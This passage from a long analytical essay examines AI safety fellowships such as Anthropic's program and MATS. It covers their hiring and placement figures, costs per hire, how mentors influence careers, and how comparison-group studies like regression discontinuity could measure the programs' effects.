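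The December figures come from Blockchain News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program*. A month later, Anthropic counted offers in its call for applications, and it kept that wording in the spring. The June range comes from *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026). By autumn, Anthropic was again counting people who joined.

Some fellows decline their offers, so fewer are hired than receive offers. If 40% of fellows receive an offer and 88% of those accept, about 35% join (0.40 × 0.88 = 0.35), so the January and autumn figures could describe the same hiring. An 88% acceptance rate is realistic. American employers reported that rate for their 2024–25 interns, according to *Intern Conversion Rate Hits Highest Mark in Five Years*, a survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers. The December figure is harder to reconcile with the other two, because if 40% of the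 first cohort had already joined, an offer rate only slightly above 40% would mean that almost nobody had declined.

The early percentages also describe very few people. Anthropic planned its pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, so 40% would be four to six people, and one person's decision could move the rate by seven to ten points. Rates from 25% to 50% would not be surprising across several cohorts this small, even if Anthropic applied the same standard to all of them.

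The hiring rate can also fall while the number of hires rises. If Anthropic hired 6 of 15 fellows from one cohort and 17 of 50 from the next, its overall hiring rate would drop from 40% after the first cohort to 35% after the second, while the number of former fellows on staff would grow from 6 to 23.

Anthropic has probably hired dozens of fellows, but the published figures are too limited to give a more precise number. The 35% hiring rate in the autumn call covers past cohorts only, while the 200 fellows are everyone who has participated since early 2025, presumably including people still in the middle of a placement. Multiplying the two to get about 70 hires could therefore be misleading. If 120 fellows had finished, 35% of them would be 42 people. The rate may also leave out fellows who went to other teams, because Anthropic counts people who joined "to work full-time on AI safety", and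 it may include people who have since left or moved to different work.

The same problem could explain much of the drop in the publication rate. Anthropic gives the 65% directly after the total of 200 and does not limit it to past cohorts. If it applies to all 200, about 130 fellows have published. If 40 of the 200 were still working on their projects and had not yet published, the rate among those who had finished would be 130 out of 160, or 81%, close to the earlier rate. But the rate may really have fallen as the program grew. Because fellows often write together, 130 published fellows would not mean 130 papers.

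Anthropic says much less about fellows it doesn't hire. It says it has supported "many more" to work full-time on safety elsewhere, which could mean that more fellows went elsewhere than joined the company, or only that quite a few went elsewhere. Some will also have gone back to a university, returned to their old profession or started another fellowship. Without a count for each group, nobody outside the company can say what usually happens to a fellow who doesn't get an offer. OpenAI's fellowship will have no placement record until after its first cohort finishes in February.

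### Where MATS alumni work

MATS has a longer record. Its 2024 survey covered alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. MATS reported that, of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities.

The 72 replies came from 46% of alumni, so there were about 157 alumni in total. Of those who replied, 78% worked on alignment. The share among all alumni would be about 36% if none of the others did and about 90% if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who had left the field had less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share was probably below 78%.

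The 1.4% figure represents one person. MATS originally published 7%, or five people, but corrected it because two of the five had not finished the program in the period the survey covered and two others had replied too late to be counted. Including the two late replies would have made the share 4.1%. MATS also published how the three eligible alumni described their work. One was on the "pretraining team at Anthropic", another did "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, so it is clearly capabilities research. The numbers are tiny, but both clear cases were at Anthropic, which now runs the largest company fellowship.

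The survey shows much less clearly how many people went to the companies. MATS explained in a comment that alumni on frontier developers' safety teams had generally chosen "alignment/control", the same answer as those at nonprofits. One respondent was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic to work on model organisms, and planned to pause a doctorate for the foreseeable future. This may well be a success for AI safety, as it appears in the survey, but it is also a move from a university to a company. Another respondent had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London to develop an idea from MATS. Many others were pursuing academic careers or considering government and policy work.

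According to MATS, a third of the 36 people who stayed for the extension after the winter 2023–24 program were doing independent research about five months after it. Of the group, 61% worked on AI safety full-time and another 22% did some safety work. Independent research can be a career, but people often do it on a grant while they look for a job. One respondent to the alumni survey had spent years applying for safety positions and found living on short-term grants too stressful. A placement record from the first few months after a fellowship may therefore understate how many people the companies eventually hire.

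MATS later began to report that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. In autumn 2025, it applied this figure to people who had finished before 2025, which sensibly leaves out those still looking for a job. A few months later, it gave about the same figure for alumni in general. The autumn announcement adds that over 200 alumni work at a list of organizations that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the policy institute RAND, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. It does not give the number at the three companies, which could be a small fraction of the 200 or most of them.

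### How many end up in capabilities research

Someone at MATS has since given a less flattering figure of eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio puts about 10% in capabilities. That share would be lower if the 80% includes independent researchers and the ratio does not.

The 2024 survey's ratio was about 35 to 1, but it depended on one person. If MATS had counted all three eligible alumni, it would have been about 12 to 1, which is closer to the newer ratio of 8 to 1. Later cohorts may also have gone to capabilities teams more often, some alumni may have changed jobs, and the newer figure may include people who never answered surveys. MATS has not published the data behind the newer ratio, so it is impossible to tell which of these explanations matters most.

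Whether 8 to 1 is a good result depends on how much harm an extra capabilities researcher does. The same person at MATS guessed that a program would do as much good as harm if it sent one typical researcher into safety for every 100 it sent into capabilities, although 1 to 10 would also be a reasonable guess. The argument is that far fewer people work on safety, so each addition there makes a larger difference. This is plausible for an average engineer joining a huge industry, but weaker for someone joining the pretraining team of a leading developer, because that team is small and its work determines how capable the company's next model will be.

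A 2025 dataset provides a rough outside check. It covers 647 current fellows and alumni of nine programs, none run by an AI developer. One researcher reviewed their profiles by hand and estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, held jobs at frontier developers outside the safety teams. The dataset includes 218 people from MATS and 118 from GovAI. The other seven programs are smaller, and several train people for policy or journalism.

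This estimate is also approximate. Its author used AI tools to extract the data, decided case by case what counted as safety work, and described the results as directional. Some jobs outside the safety teams are not capabilities jobs, since companies also employ lawyers, recruiters and policy staff. People who train in policy are unlikely to end up writing training code, so the share at MATS is probably higher than the average over all nine programs. If all 30 came from MATS, they would be about 14% of its people in the dataset, so an average of 4.5% is compatible with roughly 10% at MATS.

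A fellowship isn't always followed by a job. About 11% of fellows in the dataset did another fellowship afterwards. At MATS, 7% did another afterwards and 15% had done one before. Someone who did three fellowships can appear in the success figures of all three programs, even though each may have contributed only a little.

### The missing breakdown by mentor

None of these records group fellows by their mentor's employer. That comparison matters most here because everyone at MATS gets much the same stipend, housing and research management, but only some have a mentor from a company.

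To use invented numbers, such a breakdown might show that 45% of fellows with company mentors later worked at a frontier developer, compared with 25% of those with outside mentors. Knowing how many joined their own mentor's employer would be even more useful. If fellows with Anthropic mentors went to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in similar proportions, they probably had skills or interests that all three companies wanted. If they went overwhelmingly to Anthropic, the mentor's reference and contacts would look more important. Neither result would prove that the mentor caused the move, since people who want to work at Anthropic tend to choose Anthropic mentors.

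A table comparing each mentor's employer with the fellow's current employer, with separate columns for safety and other jobs, would not need to identify anyone. An outsider could build much of it from the mentor lists that MATS publishes and the professional profiles of its alumni. The main difficulty would be finding out which mentor supervised each fellow, especially in the old megastream, where a fellow could end up with a mentor from Redwood. MATS already has that information, and said in 2024 that it was researching where each of its alumni worked.

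### Are the programs mainly a recruiting pipeline?

A program that exists mainly to recruit should state hiring as its main purpose, hire most of the suitable people it tries out, and offer little to those it rejects.

In its postings, Anthropic openly states that it wants both to hire fellows and to widen the field. In its 2025 advertisement for a program lead, it expected the lead to work with outside programs on "research and talent sourcing and development", so it saw independent programs partly as a place to find staff. But the lead would also help place fellows at other safety organizations, which Anthropic would have no reason to pay for if it only wanted to recruit.

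Anthropic's conversion rate of 35% is well below that of an ordinary internship. NACE found that American employers converted an average of 63.1% of their 2024–25 interns into full-time staff, the highest rate in five years. Anthropic's offer rate, reported as just over 40%, also looks low. NACE's *Intern Offer and Conversion Rates Fall, Acceptances Rise* found that employers made full-time offers to 62% of their interns even in the previous year, when offers were at a five-year low.

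The NACE survey is only a loose benchmark, because most of the 284 organizations in its latest edition are nothing like an AI developer and many of their interns were students applying for their first job. Internships at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be a better comparison, but I know of no published conversion rates for those. A low conversion rate also doesn't rule out recruitment as the fellowship's purpose, since a company with very high standards might run one only to find staff and still turn down two thirds of the fellows. The comparison does show that Anthropic's fellowship is a less reliable route to a job than an ordinary internship, which applicants should know before they leave a secure position for it.

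Fellows who are not hired also benefit, which is the best evidence that the program does more than recruit. If over 65% of fellows publish and about 35% join Anthropic, then at least 30% publish without joining, even if every hire also published. This assumes that both percentages cover the same people, which they may not. Those fellows leave with a paper, a well-known co-author and some experience of the field, all of which other employers value. They were also paid well for four months. A company that only wanted to test future employees could have given everyone private coding tasks, which would have left the people it didn't hire with no published work.

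The conversion rate is the share of fellows who became staff, and people can easily confuse it with the share of new staff who had been fellows or collaborators. Anthropic described the second share in its advertisement for a program lead, which credited the fellowship and similar programs with a majority of its Alignment Science team's recent hires. If 60 fellows finish and 20 of them join a team that hires 30 people that year, former fellows make up two thirds of the new staff, but the conversion rate is one third.

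Fellowships were probably the Alignment Science team's main recruiting channel in 2025, which alone would give Anthropic reason to keep them, but for most fellows the program has not led to a job at the company. I think "mainly a recruiting pipeline" fairly describes what the team gets from the program in staff, but it is a poor description of what the program produces overall.

### What a hire costs

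If recruitment were the fellowship's only benefit, Anthropic would be paying a lot for each hire. The stipend (about $67,000) and research budget (about $60,000) total $127,000 per fellow. If 35% of fellows join, that is roughly $360,000 per hire. At a conversion rate of 25% it would be about $510,000, and at 50% about $250,000.

This leaves out benefits, workspaces, the cost of selecting from thousands of applicants, and above all mentors' time. If a mentor spends three hours a week on each fellow and the company values that time at $250 an hour, mentoring adds about $13,000 per fellow, or $37,000 per hire. That brings the total to roughly $400,000. The real cost could be much higher, because mentoring takes senior researchers away from their own work.

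For comparison, Anthropic pays its senior residents at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000, so each hire costs about a year's pay for someone established in another field. This is expensive for a job trial, but not absurd in an industry where, as Rumage notes, some companies have offered top researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An employer also learns far more from four months of joint work than from a day of interviews, and one bad hire on a small research team can be expensive.

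But this calculation attributes the whole cost to hiring and assigns no value to the research. Four months of a researcher's time would cost about $117,000 at the lower end of the residents' pay. If a fellow produces a little more than half as much useful research as that researcher would, the research alone justifies the $67,000 stipend. The compute would cost the same whoever used it. In that case Anthropic spends almost nothing extra to find its new staff, and it could reasonably run the program even if it never made an offer.

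The program also deserves some credit for fellows who go elsewhere. If 80% of Anthropic's fellows stayed in AI safety, the share MATS reports for its own alumni, the cost per researcher in the field would be about $160,000. Anthropic has not published such a figure, so this is only a guess. For MATS, the same calculation gives about $51,000, using Ryan Kidd's estimate of $40,800 for each additional fellow and not counting the extension. MATS looks much cheaper, partly because it pays smaller stipends and partly because companies and other employers provide its mentors for free. All these estimates include people who would have entered the field anyway, and excluding them would require a comparison group.

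### Former fellows who become mentors

A hire can also affect later fellows if the new employee becomes a mentor. Sara Price is the clearest example. She studied at Duke and New York University, worked in machine learning, and attended MATS in 2024, where she chose among other people's research ideas. By late 2025, MATS listed her as one of the Anthropic mentors in the megastream. In January 2026 she was also a potential mentor for Anthropic's own fellowship. By that November she was leading the company's Alignment Training team and was a potential mentor for its residency, the third program in which she was offering research ideas to newcomers.

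This can matter even without a high conversion rate. Suppose ten mentors each supervise four fellows in a year, the company hires 14 of the 40, and half of those hired eventually become mentors. That year's fellows would add seven mentors to the original ten. After a few such years, most of the people pitching projects could be former fellows.

If fellows absorb their mentors' research taste, as Nanda expects, this loop would pass it on to people who never met the original mentors. A question that the first group neglected could stay neglected for years, even if nobody decided to exclude it. But former fellows know what it is like to have a week to choose a project, so they may give newcomers more freedom. Those who had a nonprofit mentor at MATS may also bring outside ideas into the company. Price's career shows that the loop exists, but not which of these effects is stronger. Anthropic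 does not say how many of its mentors were once fellows.

The same thing happens outside the companies. Marius Hobbhahn went through MATS, became chief executive of Apollo Research, and now mentors at MATS himself.

### Former fellows who start their own organizations

Founders like Hobbhahn are the main evidence that fellowships do more than supply the companies with staff. By MATS's count, about 10% of the alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded an active safety or security start-up. MATS counts nonprofits such as Apollo and Timaeus as start-ups, along with companies such as Atla AI and Leap Labs. There are fewer organizations than founders, because several alumni can found one together.

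MATS seems to have been important for at least some of them. Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", and a respondent to the 2024 alumni survey made the same point in similar words. MATS quoted respondents anonymously, so this may have been Hobbhahn rather than an independent source. Founders tend to be generous about the programs that helped them, but Hobbhahn was there and can judge better than most.

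One founder can do more to widen the choice of research problems than several people who take jobs. Someone who joins a company mostly works on its agenda, while a founder can set a new one, hire people for it and train others. Apollo is already doing this, with two streams of its own in the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027. A fellow in one of them can learn to study scheming from an organization that another fellow started, without working for a developer. Not every start-up adds this variety, and some will choose problems that the big companies will pay to have solved.

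In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to found organizations or build up the field. The track may raise the share of founders among its alumni, or just attract people who would have founded something anyway. Anthropic counts the fellows who join its staff but has published no figure for those who start their own organizations.

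## What studies with comparison groups show about mentors and funders

Placement records don't show what fellows would be doing if the program had rejected them. Finding out requires a comparison group of similar people who did not take part. In 2026, an evaluation specialist from outside the field audited 17 AI safety training programs, including MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison-group study, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomized trial.

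Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had defined success before a cohort began. Only AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessment warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and might have entered the field without it. After the audit, ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, published its own impact assessment and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

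The programs are small and busy, and few of their staff are trained in evaluation, so the lack of comparison groups is understandable. But the programs score their applicants, reject most of them, and keep their contact details, so the rejected applicants could serve as a comparison group.

### What would have happened anyway

When a fellow finishes a program and joins a company's safety team, the program has added a researcher to the field only if the fellow would not have joined without it and the company would not have hired someone just as good. If either condition fails, the program has mostly changed who has the job.

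Programs that try to estimate what fellows would have done without them ask the fellows themselves. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This figure combines people who were fairly sure they needed the program with people who couldn't rule it out. In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The audit treats this as a warning sign because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without the program. That suspicion is reasonable, although someone willing to work unpaid for ten weeks would still need to find a mentor.

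The employer's side is harder to check, and none of the 17 programs has published anything on it. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours has come closest by noting 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. A simple method would be to ask each hiring manager who else was in the final round and what the team would have done if the former fellow had not applied.

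The answer probably depends on the kind of job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a field with many junior researchers and too few experienced ones to mentor them. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and the review predicts that demand for juniors will fall further as AI systems improve. A fellowship may add little by producing another competent beginner, but it adds more if it produces a researcher who can work alone. A program can also help an employer without adding anyone to the field, by sorting through thousands of applicants the employer would otherwise have to screen.

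A company could influence the field even if it would have filled every job anyway. If it hires a former fellow instead of an equally good outside candidate, its team is the same size but includes someone who has already spent four months learning how the team thinks.

### MATS's replies

MATS responded to the audit by saying its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would eventually have done so on their own. It also argued that the program pays modestly and carries less prestige than a job at a good safety organization, so presumably anyone with a better offer would take it. MATS does think some alumni would not have been hired without the program, and gives Sara Price, now at Anthropic, as an example.

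Speeding up fellows' careers is a legitimate aim, and a comparison group could measure it. If fellows start their first safety job eight months after applying and similar rejected applicants start theirs after 20 months, the program has saved fellows a year. MATS's survey has only self-reports on this. In it, 10% of alumni said the program brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Accepting a place suggests that a fellow had no better offer that day, but some fellows might well have had one by the following spring, which weakens the argument about better offers.

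Commenters also proposed choosing one cohort by lottery from the best applicants. MATS objected that each cohort matters too much when advanced AI may be only a few years away, and that even slightly weaker fellows would waste its best mentors' time. Those mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS sees them as its main clients, more than the fellows. MATS also noted that its most valuable results, such as new organizations, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear.

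These are serious objections to a lottery, especially one that overrides mentors' choices. They do not apply to a study of past applicants, which would not take a place from anyone or assign mentors fellows they did not want. Such a study would also avoid the wait, because people who applied in 2024 have already had two years to find a job.

MATS also said that a good evaluator would need to understand AI safety strategy as well as statistics, since nobody can directly observe whether a program has reduced the risk from AI. It added that Coefficient Giving, its main funder, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. These problems matter much more for deciding whether MATS is worth its budget than for finding out whether company mentors change where people work, because a former fellow's employer is usually public.

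### Whether young scientists take after their mentors

Other sciences have better evidence on mentors. Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, followed the training and later work of academic biomedical scientists. Young scientists whose advisers patented their discoveries became more likely to patent their own, and the researchers concluded that the advisers had passed on their attitude to commercial science.

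An alternative explanation is that young scientists with commercial interests look for advisers who share those interests. Liu and colleagues addressed this in two ways and also used qualitative evidence to check that influence was a plausible explanation.

One way was to give people different weights. If 80 of 100 young scientists with applied interests choose an adviser who patents, but only 20 of 100 with basic interests do, a straight comparison would mostly compare applied scientists with basic ones. So each person's weight is one divided by the probability that someone with their interests has the kind of adviser they had. The 80 applied scientists with patenting advisers count 1.25 times each, and the 20 with other advisers count five times each, which makes 100 on both sides. The same calculation balances the basic scientists. This method can only balance characteristics that somebody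 has recorded.

The other method was to use an instrumental variable, something that affects which adviser a person gets but doesn't otherwise affect whether they later patent. This can also account for unrecorded differences, if the assumption holds. In a fellowship, the instrument could be which mentors happened to have a free place that season.

Liu and colleagues also explain how influence can occur when people choose their own mentors. They call the matching "partially deliberate" because people pair up over the few things that matter most to them at the time and are then exposed to everything else about the other person. A fellow might choose an Anthropic mentor for an interpretability project without thinking much about the mentor's opinion of universities. Four months later, the fellow may have absorbed the idea that serious safety research needs to happen inside a frontier developer.

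The explanation does not fit a fellow who chose the mentor because of the mentor's employer. To use Liu and colleagues' approach, a researcher would first need to know why each fellow wanted that mentor.

Random assignment avoids this difficulty. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned each student a mentor who either was or was not an entrepreneur. Having an entrepreneur as a mentor made students more likely to pursue entrepreneurial careers, including by joining an early-stage venture. The effect was particularly strong for students whose parents were not entrepreneurs.

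Of these studies, this one most resembles a fellowship, because the mentoring was part of a single class rather than years of joint research. It suggests that brief mentoring by one person can change a career. The result for students without entrepreneurial parents also suggests that a mentor matters most to people who know nobody else in that line of work. In AI safety, those would be newcomers who have never met another safety researcher.

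### What happens when the money changes

A funder can influence researchers without supervising them. The most thorough study here, *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023), examines what researchers do when federal money becomes scarce. It uses grant, tax and census records from 2001 to 2017 for about 18,000 people at 22 American universities.

The study looked for narrow fields in which federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40% and later recovered, because researchers with private funding differ in many ways from those without it, which could bias a direct comparison. Such cuts often come from budget politics and have little to do with the quality of anyone's work. Babina and colleagues found 61 programs with these cuts and compared about 1,300 researchers who had depended on them with 16,700 whose programs had never had a large cut. This difference-in-differences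 design measures the effect as the change among affected researchers minus the change among unaffected ones. It relies on the two groups having been on similar paths before the cut, and for the main results they appear to have been.

| Outcome for researchers in a field with a cut | Change |
|---|---|
| Their federal funding | Down 28% |
| Their total funding | Down 14% |
| Their private funding, in fields that had any | Up 29% |
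| Chance of patenting in a given year | Roughly doubled, from a base of 0.23% |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up in a given year | Down about 80%, from a base of 0.23% |
| Number of publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of working at a university | Down about 30%, from a base of about 50% |

The large percentages for patents and start-ups describe rare events. About two in 1,000 researchers would normally patent in a year, and about five would after a cut. The publication result covers only biomedical journals and is noisier than the others. Most of the lost papers were the more basic, more cited kind.

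Babina and colleagues think contracts explain much of this pattern. A federal grant usually leaves researchers free to publish their results or build a company on them, while a corporate sponsor usually claims broad rights. When a private firm owned one of these patents, that firm had funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

But the study does not isolate the effect of company money. Affected researchers had less funding overall, as well as a larger share of it from private sources, and having less funding could by itself explain some of the lost papers and academic jobs.

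It also offers little support for the idea that private funding draws people into established companies. In the abstract of an earlier version, Babina reported that a larger share of private funding made researchers more likely to join an existing firm. In a footnote to the published version, the team reports no consistent effect on employment at older firms. Researchers hit by a funding cut were also less likely to join young high-tech companies. Anyone who cites this research as proof that corporate funding turns academics into corporate employees is relying on the result from the earlier version.

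There is better evidence that losing public money pushes people out of universities. In *Retreating from Science*, Gross studies the US military's cut of nearly two thirds in its support for university research in the 1970s. Early-career scientists who had military funding in 1970 became more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Companies did not need to change these scientists' views to attract them, because working at a university had become a worse option. If the same is true of AI safety, where a fellow later works may depend as much on how many paid positions exist outside the companies as on what a mentor says.

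### How far this applies to a four-month fellowship

A company-mentored fellowship should have a stronger influence than these studies suggest, for several reasons. The mentor works for a company that might hire the fellow, which was not generally true of the biomedical advisers or the mentors in the entrepreneurship class. Fellows also work full-time on one project, and many are new to the field. AI safety is small enough that one well-known referee can decide whether a fellow has a chance at a large share of the available jobs.

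Other features of fellowships should make this influence weaker. A biomedical scientist may spend years in an adviser's laboratory, while a fellow leaves after four months. Fellows usually publish their results, so the main safety fellowships have no close equivalent to the contracts that seem to drive the patent findings. The Conceptual Reasoning fellowship, whose training tasks are private, is closer to a sponsored research contract. Fellows also meet researchers from other organizations, and some arrive after a long career with firm opinions. Those who already wanted to work at the company can't move much further toward it.

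The most likely effect of these fellowships is on where fellows work and what kind of work seems normal to them. Eesley and Wang found that even a brief relationship can influence a career choice. A lasting change in someone's views about which problems are important probably takes longer, and none of these studies measured it.

These studies also examine mentors and funding separately, while a company-run program supplies both. Comparing MATS with Anthropic's fellowship could help separate the two effects, because philanthropists pay for MATS fellows and some Anthropic staff mentor in both programs. If the fellows those mentors supervise go on to the same kinds of jobs from either program, it probably matters little who pays the stipend. The two programs admit people differently, though, so this comparison too would need applicants who were close to the admission cutoff.

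### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

The usual way to compare near-miss applicants with those who were narrowly admitted is called a regression discontinuity.

Imagine a fellowship that scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone with 80 or more. Eighteen months later, it looks up how many at each score work on AI safety:

| Score | Decision | Share working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
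| 50 | Rejected | 30% |
| 70 | Rejected | 50% |
| 79 | Rejected | 59% |
| 80 | Admitted | 72% |
| 88 | Admitted | 80% |

If the average fellow scored 88 and the average rejected applicant scored 50, the program could report that 80% of its fellows work in the field, compared with 30% of the applicants it rejected. But even among people who never took part, the share rises by one point for each point of score, so the 38-point difference in average scores accounts for 38 points of the 50-point gap. The other 12 points are the estimated effect of the program. They appear as a jump at the cutoff, where the trend among rejected applicants predicts 60% but the actual share is 72%.

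A researcher would fit the equation Y = a + bD + c(S − 80) + dD(S − 80). Here Y is the outcome, S is the score, and D is 1 for people the program admitted and 0 for everyone else. The researcher wants to estimate b, the jump in the outcome at the cutoff. The terms with c and d let the trend have a different slope on each side. In the example, a is 60, b is 12, c is 1 and d is 0.

The method fails if staff raise favored applicants' scores above the cutoff, or if something else changes at the same score. Researchers can partly check for this by comparing what applicants had achieved before applying. If those just above the cutoff already had many more papers than those just below it, the two groups were not comparable.

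The Dutch national science funder gives early-career grants of €250,000 to the recent doctoral graduates whose applications score highest. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares applicants ranked one or two places above the cutoff for funding with those ranked one or two places below it.

| Later outcome | Narrow winners | Narrow losers |
|---|---|---|
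| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Eight years after the competition, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in other grants than the narrow losers. No similar gap appeared between other neighboring ranks, which is good evidence that the early grant caused it. Yet publications and citations did not jump at the funding cutoff, either before or after the competition. The grant seems to have improved the winners' careers without making their research measurably better.

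Part of the gap arose because narrow losers applied less often for mid-career grants. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 44% of narrow winners and 25% of narrow losers got one. If the winners had applied only as often as the losers, about 18% of them would have won a grant instead of 26%, so the difference in applications accounts for roughly half of the 16-point gap.

The effect of rejection itself makes any similar study of a fellowship harder to interpret. Someone whom Anthropic narrowly rejects may conclude that the company does not want them and never apply for a job there. A comparison would then find that more fellows than rejected applicants got jobs at Anthropic, but some of the difference would arise because the rejection letter discouraged people from applying.

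### Two warnings from later research

A single study can greatly overestimate an effect. RoRI, an institute that studies how research funding works, reported in *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’* that the Dutch result holds in general across several funders and countries, but the effect was much smaller. The study covered 109,624 applications to 14 grant programs. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers later obtained funding from the same funder. Among those close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the programs had no strict cutoff, so this comparison is less clean than the Dutch one. Even so, most of the visible advantage of early winners seems to have existed before they won. If AI safety fellowships are at all similar, a simple comparison of fellows with rejected applicants would greatly exaggerate the programs'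 effect.

Comparisons can also mislead when they leave out people who drop out. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Those who missed received about $290,000 less per person from the agency over the next five years, but later produced work with more impact, as if failure had made them stronger. RoRI's researchers found a similar pattern among people who applied again, but not when they followed all applicants. They think this is probably because unsuccessful applicants kept applying mainly if their research was already doing well.

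Researchers studying fellowships could easily make this mistake. If a program narrowly rejects 20 applicants and only the ten most determined stay in the field, comparing those ten with former fellows would make the fellowship look useless or even harmful. They also have to track the rejected applicants who became software engineers or went back to physics.

A study of fellowships that counted only papers could miss a real effect on careers. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British applicants, found that winning an early grant led to more research income later but to no other difference in academic output overall. However, women who won improved their citations and influence more than women who applied unsuccessfully.

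### Why one cohort is too small

AI safety cohorts range from about a dozen people to MATS's 120, and only applicants near the admission cutoff are useful for this purpose. Suppose that in a cohort of 120, the last 20 people admitted are similar enough to the first 20 rejected to compare the two groups. If 75% of the admitted group and 60% of the rejected group later work on AI safety, the difference is 15 points with a margin of error of about 29 points, which is compatible with a huge benefit or moderate harm. In a cohort of 12, there might be only three people on each side of the cutoff.

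A study needs roughly n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² people in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups. The 7.84 comes from the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For shares of 75% and 60%, n is about 150, which takes eight cohorts if each adds 20 usable people to each group. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could reach that number alone in under three years, or sooner if it used past applicants. Smaller programs would have to combine their data.

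Data from different programs are hard to combine because reviewers, even on one panel, may mean different things by the same score. At MATS, each stream ranks its own finalists, so there are many small cutoffs instead of one. Bol and colleagues handled a similar situation by comparing each applicant's distance from the cutoff in their own competition, which would work here too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that some fellowships leave places empty because too few applicants meet their standard. The next person on their list was then rejected for missing that standard, though probably not by much, rather than for lack of places.

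Applicants who narrowly miss a place also usually pursue something else. Someone MATS rejects in May might start at Astra in the autumn, so the study would measure the benefit of MATS over the applicant's next option, which could itself be a company-mentored fellowship.

A more basic objection is that this method measures the effect on the last people admitted, while a program may exist mainly for its best three fellows. The audit's author replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is a good answer when the question is whether a program brings people into the field, but a weaker one for company influence, because outstanding fellows have several good options and a mentor may well determine which one they choose.

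### An outcome that would reveal company influence

Most proposals for such a study would count how many people work on AI safety after 18 months. Company mentors could have a large effect without changing that number, because someone who moves from a university safety group to Anthropic's safety team is counted both before and after the move.

To find company influence, researchers should record the employer. They should also compare fellows with other fellows. Narrowly admitted and narrowly rejected applicants to Anthropic's program differ in whether they had a mentor, a stipend and four months to do research, and any of these could lead to a job at a developer. MATS could hold most of this constant, because some of its applicants presumably just miss a place with a company mentor and join a nonprofit's stream instead. Here is an invented result:

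| 18 months later | Narrowly got a company mentor | Narrowly missed one and had a nonprofit mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Works on AI safety anywhere | 80% | 80% |
| Works on safety at a frontier developer | 40% | 25% |
| Works on safety elsewhere | 40% | 55% |

A study that measured only entry into the field would find no difference between these groups, even though company mentors had moved 15% of their fellows from other organizations to the developers. The percentages must cover everyone who started the program, including those who later left safety research, or the comparison will repeat the mistake of excluding dropouts.

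Detecting a difference between 40% and 25% again takes about 150 people in each group. The megastream made six offers in summer 2026. Even if all six had gone to applicants near the cutoff, a study would need 25 such cohorts, which would take more than eight years at three a year. To finish sooner, it would have to add the OpenAI and Google DeepMind streams, and probably Astra, and include applicants somewhat further from the cutoff.

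To test whether fellows' research taste changed, a study could ask both groups to rank research proposals on arrival and again at the end, before anyone has a job offer. A difference in where they later work would not show this. Neither would the topics former fellows work on, because those the company hired work on its problems as part of their job. Provided that the rankings are reasonably reliable, a study using them would also need fewer participants than one using a yes-or-no outcome such as employment, because they record how much each fellow's judgments changed.

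## What insiders and critics argue about independence

People who have worked in or around these fellowships can describe pressures that don't appear in papers or hiring figures, but most of them have a stake. Company staff want strong applicants, program directors need funding, critics often recruit from the same pool, and former fellows may still need a reference. Much of the debate happens in forum comments, which people write quickly for readers who already know the field. A speaker's stake matters most for factual claims that nobody else can check, since a biased speaker can still make a good argument.

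### Whether fellows should go to the frontier developers

The most serious charge is that fellowships move people who are worried about AI into the companies building it. In late 2025, during a forum debate about whether the field needs more founders, a critic who hires for a nonprofit in the same community argued that this has made the field less honest. In the critic's view, safety researchers' main achievement has been to produce evidence of how hard the problem is, and those who join frontier developers undo much of that work because they come under pressure to play down the difficulty and the danger. The critic also doubted that applied safety work had made much practical difference, because Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, seemed about as well aligned as anything from Anthropic.

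MATS's leadership replied that Anthropic's safety work has some value and that more people should do such work, both there and at Kimi's developer. They see the task as a race to reduce the extra burden of making AI safe at every stage of development.

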